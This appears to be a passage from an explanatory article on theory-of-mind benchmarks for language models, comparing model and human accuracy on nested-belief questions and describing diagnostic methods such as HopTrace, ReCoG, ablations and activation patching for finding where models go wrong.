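| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| People | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |

Before the check, people, o3-mini and Gemma had almost the same number of differences. After the incorrect ones were removed, people had by far the fewest. If the judge was equally accurate on the other five dialogues, people would move from third place to first, with about 830 differences across all six dialogues, compared with about 1,000 for Gemma, 1,080 for o3-mini and 2,460 for Claude.

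Even this corrected ranking is uncertain. The check could find only false alarms, not differences that the judge had missed, and a model may be more likely to miss its own mistakes. The counts also depend on how much each respondent wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 may have made more mistakes partly because it recorded more beliefs, and a respondent that wrote "no change" every time would have no unsupported beliefs.

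Some of the listed differences don't look like mistakes either. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* gives an example of an unsupported belief from an utterance where the searcher just says "yes". Gemma recorded a belief about the searcher knowing where a platform and a cubicle were, and the judge listed it because the reference had no such entry. But in one of the worked examples in the models' instructions, a "yes" follows a question about a filing cabinet, and the annotation fills in what each person now thinks the other believes. Gemma seems to have followed that example.

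Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that models infer mental states from patterns in language and don't understand the physical situation. The models recorded more unsupported beliefs than people did, and correcting for the judge's false alarms would probably widen that gap. However, neither the models nor the people working from the words could see the building, and those people also made many mistakes. The study is better evidence that the task is hard without the video than that models and people fail for different reasons. A single independent judge, with people checking a sample from every dialogue, would make the comparison much more useful.

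### Why GPT-4 matched adults on short stories

Street and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about models. Their test has seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. GPT-4 was right about 89% of the mental-state statements and people about 90%, a difference well within chance. The levels below follow the study's own numbering, which includes the respondent:

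| Percentage correct | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 | 89 |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 | 84 |

People were significantly better than GPT-4 at level 5, while GPT-4 was ahead by six cases at level 6. Each level has only 14 different statements, which the researchers presented in four versions, so GPT-4's lead could come from as few as two statements.

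The human score rises from 82% at level 4 to 98% at level 5. Street and colleagues suggest that a new mental process might start at level 5. A simpler explanation is that the level-5 statements were easier. The researchers found nothing unusual about the level-4 statements that would explain the pattern, but 14 statements are too few to rule out a difference in difficulty.

Another version of GPT-4 scored 63.4% on Common-ToM, about 25 points below the first version's score on the other test. People also scored lower on Common-ToM, by about 10 points. Guessing would get about half the questions right on either test. The difference between the tasks therefore seems to matter more than the difference between the two GPT-4 versions.

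Street and colleagues wrote complete stories, some of which state the nested belief outright, and checked every statement for unclear wording. On Common-ToM, a respondent often has to judge from a few turns of dialogue whether someone has accepted a remark. A respondent can do well on the stories without being good at making that judgment.

The study by Street and colleagues had 29,259 participants, far more than the other two. Each person read the story twice and then judged a single statement. Some could still see the story while answering, but this made no significant difference. Rereading might still have helped in HopToM, because remembering a complicated story for nine questions is much harder than remembering a short one for one question.

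The human score is also a majority vote, so it isn't the accuracy of a typical adult. The researchers counted a statement as correct if more than half of the people who saw that version judged it correctly. On average, about 52 people saw each version. If each person had only a 60% chance of being right, the majority would still be right about nine times out of ten.

This makes GPT-4's result more impressive, since a crowd usually does better than one of its members. It also means the human score of 90% can't be compared directly with Common-ToM's 80%, which is the average accuracy of two individuals. An evaluator who collected five answers to each Common-ToM question could easily report both the average and the majority score.

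Soubki and Rambow's survey suggests that this pattern isn't limited to these two tests. Of the 16 studies they reviewed, 12 reported human scores, which ranged from 56.7% to 93%. Models beat people on at least one measure in four of the 12, and none of those four used natural conversation. Of the 12, only Common-ToM and MindCraft did, and people scored 80% and 56.7% on them. Real conversation is apparently hard for any outsider to follow, whether a person or a model, so human scores on a story test are a poor guide to how well people would follow a phone call.

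Street and colleagues make a similar point about models, warning that their results may not carry over to dialogue. As a control, they included factual statements that were about as long as the ones about mental states but needed only recall. GPT-4 got 94% of these right, compared with 97.5% for people, so it clearly understood most of what it had read. Because Common-ToM has no such control, nobody knows whether that was also true of the phone call. An evaluator could find out by also asking people and models about what was said, such as whether A has asked about B's smoking yet.

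## Finding out why an answer was wrong

A model that wrongly answers that A knows about B's smoking may have misunderstood B's words, misjudged what A had heard by then, or lost track of who believes what about whom. The score is the same in all three cases. An evaluator can start to separate them by splitting the task into three steps:

1. Reading the dialogue, which means working out what each speaker said and when.
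2. Recording each speaker's state, which for Common-ToM means the belief and common-ground labels.
3. Deriving the nested answer from those states.

The evaluator then replaces one step with a correct version and runs the test again. If the score rises a lot, the model was losing marks at that step.

### Replacing one step at a time

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, used this method on ToMi and FANToM. In those tests a character's beliefs depend on what they saw or heard, so the record is a list of who perceived each sentence. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 first made the list themselves, and on average they got 78.1% of the entries right for ToMi and 92.6% for FANToM. When the researchers then gave them a correct list along with the questions, their scores on false beliefs hardly improved. The models could mostly tell who had perceived what, but could not work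 out what the characters believed as a result.

Having a program do part of the third step helped more, raising scores on false-belief questions. The program deleted every sentence that the character had missed, according to the model's own list, and the model answered from the remaining text.

A model given a correct record in its prompt may still ignore it or lose track of it if the list is long. A small gain also doesn't show that the model's own record was good, because a model that can't derive answers from a record won't benefit from a better one. Jung and colleagues avoided this second problem by scoring the model's own record separately.

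For Common-ToM, where both speakers hear every turn, an evaluator could compare four runs instead:

| Run | Who labels the speakers' states | What derives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | The model | The model |
| Correct labels in the prompt | The annotators | The model |
| Model's labels, fixed rules | The model | A program |
| Correct labels, fixed rules | The annotators | A program |

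The last run scores 100% by definition, because Soubki and colleagues used the same procedure to make the answer key. If the second run scores far above the first, the model is misreading the call or misjudging the speakers' states. Asking the model plain questions about what was said can distinguish between these two problems. If the third run scores far above the first, the model has trouble deriving the answers.

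### What ReCoG's lead is worth

Soubki and colleagues built a system of the third kind, called ReCoG. It works in three stages:

1. A version of Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters, fine-tuned on the training calls, predicts each speaker's belief label for a proposition.
2. Fixed rules turn the two belief labels into a common-ground label.
3. More fixed rules turn all the labels into a yes or no.

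ReCoG scored 71.0% on the test call, compared with 64.0% for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model nearly 30 times its size. Its scores at first, second and third order were almost the same (70.4%, 71.3% and 71.2%). This is unsurprising, because a program works out every answer from the same labels and is no more likely to make a mistake on a longer question.

The common-ground rules always update both speakers alike:

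| Belief labels | Common ground for both speakers |
|---|---|
| At least one CT- | RT |
| Both CT+, or one CT+ and one PS | JA or IN |
| At least one NB | None |

ReCoG therefore can't represent two speakers whose versions of the common ground differ, although each speaker was annotated separately to capture such differences. It also can't represent much of the period between a question and its answer. At 25 of the 46 query points where the proposition is still open for both speakers, neither has an NB label, so the rules settle its status too early. When A has just asked about the smoking, A's label is NB and B's is CT-, so the first and last rows of the table both apply and contradict each other. If the first row is applied, ReCoG's answer is that A believes B is certain, although B hasn't said anything yet.

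These faults affect few answers. Based on the published label counts, if the first stage were perfect, the rules would disagree with the answer key on about 125 of the 7,374 questions, or 1.7%. Only eight of those come from speakers whose common grounds differ. Both counts assume that the first row takes priority and that two PS labels count as a shared possibility, a case the printed rules leave out.

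ReCoG got roughly 610 of the 2,104 test questions wrong. Even if all 125 disagreements were in the test call, about 485 of its errors would have to come from wrong belief labels. ReCoG's main weakness is therefore working out what each speaker believes, a step that comes before any nesting. This is possibly because its input includes only the turns around a proposition, up to the point where the other speaker talks. If the input stops just before that turn, it leaves out the reply that the annotators relied on.

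The comparison with Mistral is also uneven. ReCoG applies the same answer rules that produced the key, so its third step matches the key's, including any errors. Mistral had to learn the effect of those rules from yes-or-no answers in three calls. ReCoG's lead shows that predicting belief labels and applying known rules works better here than learning everything from the final answers. It doesn't show that ReCoG reasons better about nested beliefs, because its language model doesn't do that reasoning.

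Soubki and colleagues go further and conclude that a language model has to model beliefs and common ground explicitly to interact naturally. It would be fairer to test this by training Mistral to predict the belief labels and giving it the same rules.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. If the test call counts as only 117 independent questions, which is the extreme case, the margin of error on ReCoG's 71.0% would be about eight percentage points either way.

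### HopTrace

You and colleagues use a similar division of labour for stories. In their method, HopTrace, a language model reads the story once and writes a record of each event. A program then answers every question from the records. For the earlier story about the cake, the records would look like this:

| Event | Where the cake is | Who knows about the event | Whose own belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
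| 1 | Fridge | Fred and Barney, who each know that the other knows | Both |
| 2 | Cupboard | Fred, who knows that Barney knows, and Barney, who doesn't know that Fred knows | Both |
| 3 | Oven | Fred | Fred |

The program finds where Fred thinks Barney thinks Fred thinks the cake is by searching back from the latest record to the first one that covers the whole chain. That is record 1, so the answer is the fridge. The program runs the same search for each shorter chain. Those searches don't affect the answer, but they show an evaluator which event determined the answer at each layer.

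You and colleagues compared HopTrace with three prompting methods on the 500 certified story questions in HopToM. One was ordinary step-by-step prompting. The others were TimeToM, which tracks beliefs over time, and RecToM, which works through the nesting recursively. The table shows average accuracy over GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Percentage correct | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
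|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

HopTrace has no real advantage at first and second order. Its advantage appears at third order, where the other methods start to track beliefs less accurately. Extended reasoning reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. At fifth order, the models averaged 57.9% when they reasoned at length and answered directly, and 85.8% when they used the same reasoning to write records for HopTrace. HopTrace also needs only one call to the model per story, compared with more than 30 for TimeToM or RecToM.

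To find out which parts of the method mattered, You and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the average loss over all 900 story questions, including the controls:

| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The records list who knew about an event, but not who knew about whom | 23.5 |
| The program steps back from one person's own belief to the next person's | 39.9 |
| The language model applies the search rules itself | 20.4 |

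The second change is the most harmful because it mixes up private and shared information. It happens to give the right answer for the cake. But if somebody had texted Fred between events 1 and 2, wrongly, that the cake was on the table, the altered program would stop at that message and answer "the table", although Barney would know nothing about the text.

In the third change, the model does the deriving step again instead of the program. The scores differ too much for the average to show where any of the four models goes wrong. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. The first two can evidently follow the rules when they are spelled out, so their remaining errors come mostly from the records. The other two have trouble with both steps.

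Each loss in the table shows only how much worse HopTrace does without that part. The losses aren't shares of the total error, since they add up to more than HopTrace's whole score on these questions (about 73%).

The most direct use of the diagnostic method was on 90 questions about the ten basic plots. HopTrace scored 73.1% with the models' own records and 100% with correct ones, so every error on those questions came from the records. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the program and the answer key have a common origin, as with ReCoG. You and colleagues certified HopToM's questions using the same kind of record and the same search rule.

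Hi-ToM is a better check on the method because other researchers wrote its stories and answers. HopTrace averaged 84.9% on it, compared with 73.3% for step-by-step prompting. But few of Hi-ToM's questions need deep reasoning, so this result is stronger evidence about whether the method transfers than about how well it handles such questions.

### Right answers to a shorter question

You et al. also examined the wrong answers of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which answered directly. On certified fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer to a shallower question, one that stops partway along the chain of beliefs. Asked where Fred thinks Barney thinks Fred thinks the cake is, a model making this mistake would answer "the cupboard", which is where Fred thinks Barney thinks it is.

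These percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because a wrong answer can match the answer to a shorter version of the question by chance. A fourth-order question has three shorter versions, and a story mentions a limited number of places. If there were five possible wrong answers and three of them were answers to the shorter versions, a model that picked a wrong answer at random would match one of those three 60% of the time.

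A second experiment makes the explanation much more convincing. The researchers blocked the model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time while it processed the question and answer, and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. A drop of d nats divides the probability by eᵈ. When the model was right, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question caused a drop of 16.7 nats for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen. Even the smaller drop divides the probability by more than 100,000. Blocking a paragraph that settled only a shorter version of the question caused a drop of half a nat or less.

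The pattern reversed for wrong answers that matched the answer to a shorter question. Hiding the paragraph that mattered for the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's, while hiding the one that mattered for the full question made almost no difference. The models had relied on the wrong evidence, and random guessing wouldn't explain that.

On Common-ToM, an evaluator would have to look for this kind of error in the 126 groups whose correct answer changes with the order.

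### Asking for the beliefs themselves

Another way to inspect the recording step is to ask the model to write its record down. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, had models read 895 short stories and list the facts, what each character believed, and what characters believed about each other's beliefs. They scored each list by F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed items that match the reference list) and recall R (the share of reference items that the model found):

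F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6% overall, with 78.5% on the facts of the story, 52.9% on first-order beliefs and 54.9% on beliefs about beliefs. For most models, the large drop was from questions about what happened to questions about what somebody believed about it. ReCoG's errors fit this pattern.

In a second task, the models received a list of beliefs and labelled each one in seven ways. One label recorded whether a belief was private to one character, shared by some of them or public to all. "Shared" is the closest to common ground. Five of the ten models recognized fewer than 15% of the shared beliefs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 78.2%. Only about 6% of the beliefs were shared, so a model could ignore this category with little effect on its overall score. In a two-person call, anything shared is also public, so part of this difficulty would disappear.

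Models that list characters' beliefs accurately don't always answer questions accurately. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Conversely, Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened. Because the model writes the list separately from its answers, an error in the list may not have affected the answer.

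The scores depend heavily on the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 72.9% against lists made by people for 21 other stories. GPT-5 judged which items matched. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, the scores of the five models they compared rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking hardly changed. A score of 61.6% therefore doesn't mean that nearly 40% of the model's beliefs were wrong.

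### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see how this affects the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mainly with Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

The model seems to tag each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and to store each drink with the tags for its character and container. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their tags to find the right drink, then fetches the word for it. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model also looks up what the observed character did.

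In one experiment, the correct answer was "coffee", and the researchers copied in activity from a second story where the correct answer was "tea". When the activity came from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which had the same position in the first story as "tea" had in the second. The copied activity must therefore have carried the drink's position rather than the word "tea". The study covers only first-order beliefs and stories that the model got right, so it is better evidence of how belief tracking works than of how it fails.

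In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The part of the models' activity that held the colour worked in nearly the same way for Anna's belief and for reality. A separate part, active at the end of the question, selected which of the two to report. The paper also includes some nested beliefs. For "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is…", the same part held the colour, but a different part selected the nested view.

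If that is right, a model could hold the correct information and still report the wrong person's view. That error would look just like an answer to a shorter question. But Steele and colleagues call the nested results preliminary, and each comes from a single model. Their stories also state the beliefs outright, which phone calls rarely do.

In their prompting experiments, two Qwen base models, which had no training in following instructions, answered 11% and 37% of the second-order questions correctly after seeing worked examples. When a prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, they answered 99% and 100% correctly. A model can therefore get a nested question wrong because it doesn't take the steps in order, even when it can do each one.

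### From error pattern to next check

A single wrong answer usually fits several explanations. If a model answers at turn 116 that A is certain B smokes, it may have used B's later reply, or it may have given B's belief when the question was about A's. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to look at all the answers for a query point, and preferably check whether the same pattern appears across many propositions. The examples below come from the smoking call unless they mention Mary.

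| Error pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| After B's reply, the answers at every order fit a B who has stopped smoking | The model misread the turn, perhaps by taking "No" to mean "No, I'm not smoking" | Ask what B said about smoking, without mentioning beliefs |
| The first-order answers are right, and a wrong nested answer is correct for a shorter chain | The model dropped a layer | Ask for the inner belief first and then the full question, and see whether the error disappears |
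| Before B's reply, the model answers that A knows B smokes | The model used later turns | Cut the dialogue at turn 116 and ask again |
| The model answers that B is certain Mary is coming, when B said "Maybe" | The model chose the wrong certainty level | Ask how sure B is in an open question, and repeat the original with "at least possibly" |
| Several strong models and careful people all give the same "wrong" answer, and it fits their other answers | The answer key is faulty | Read the turn, check the labels by hand and work through the answer rule again |
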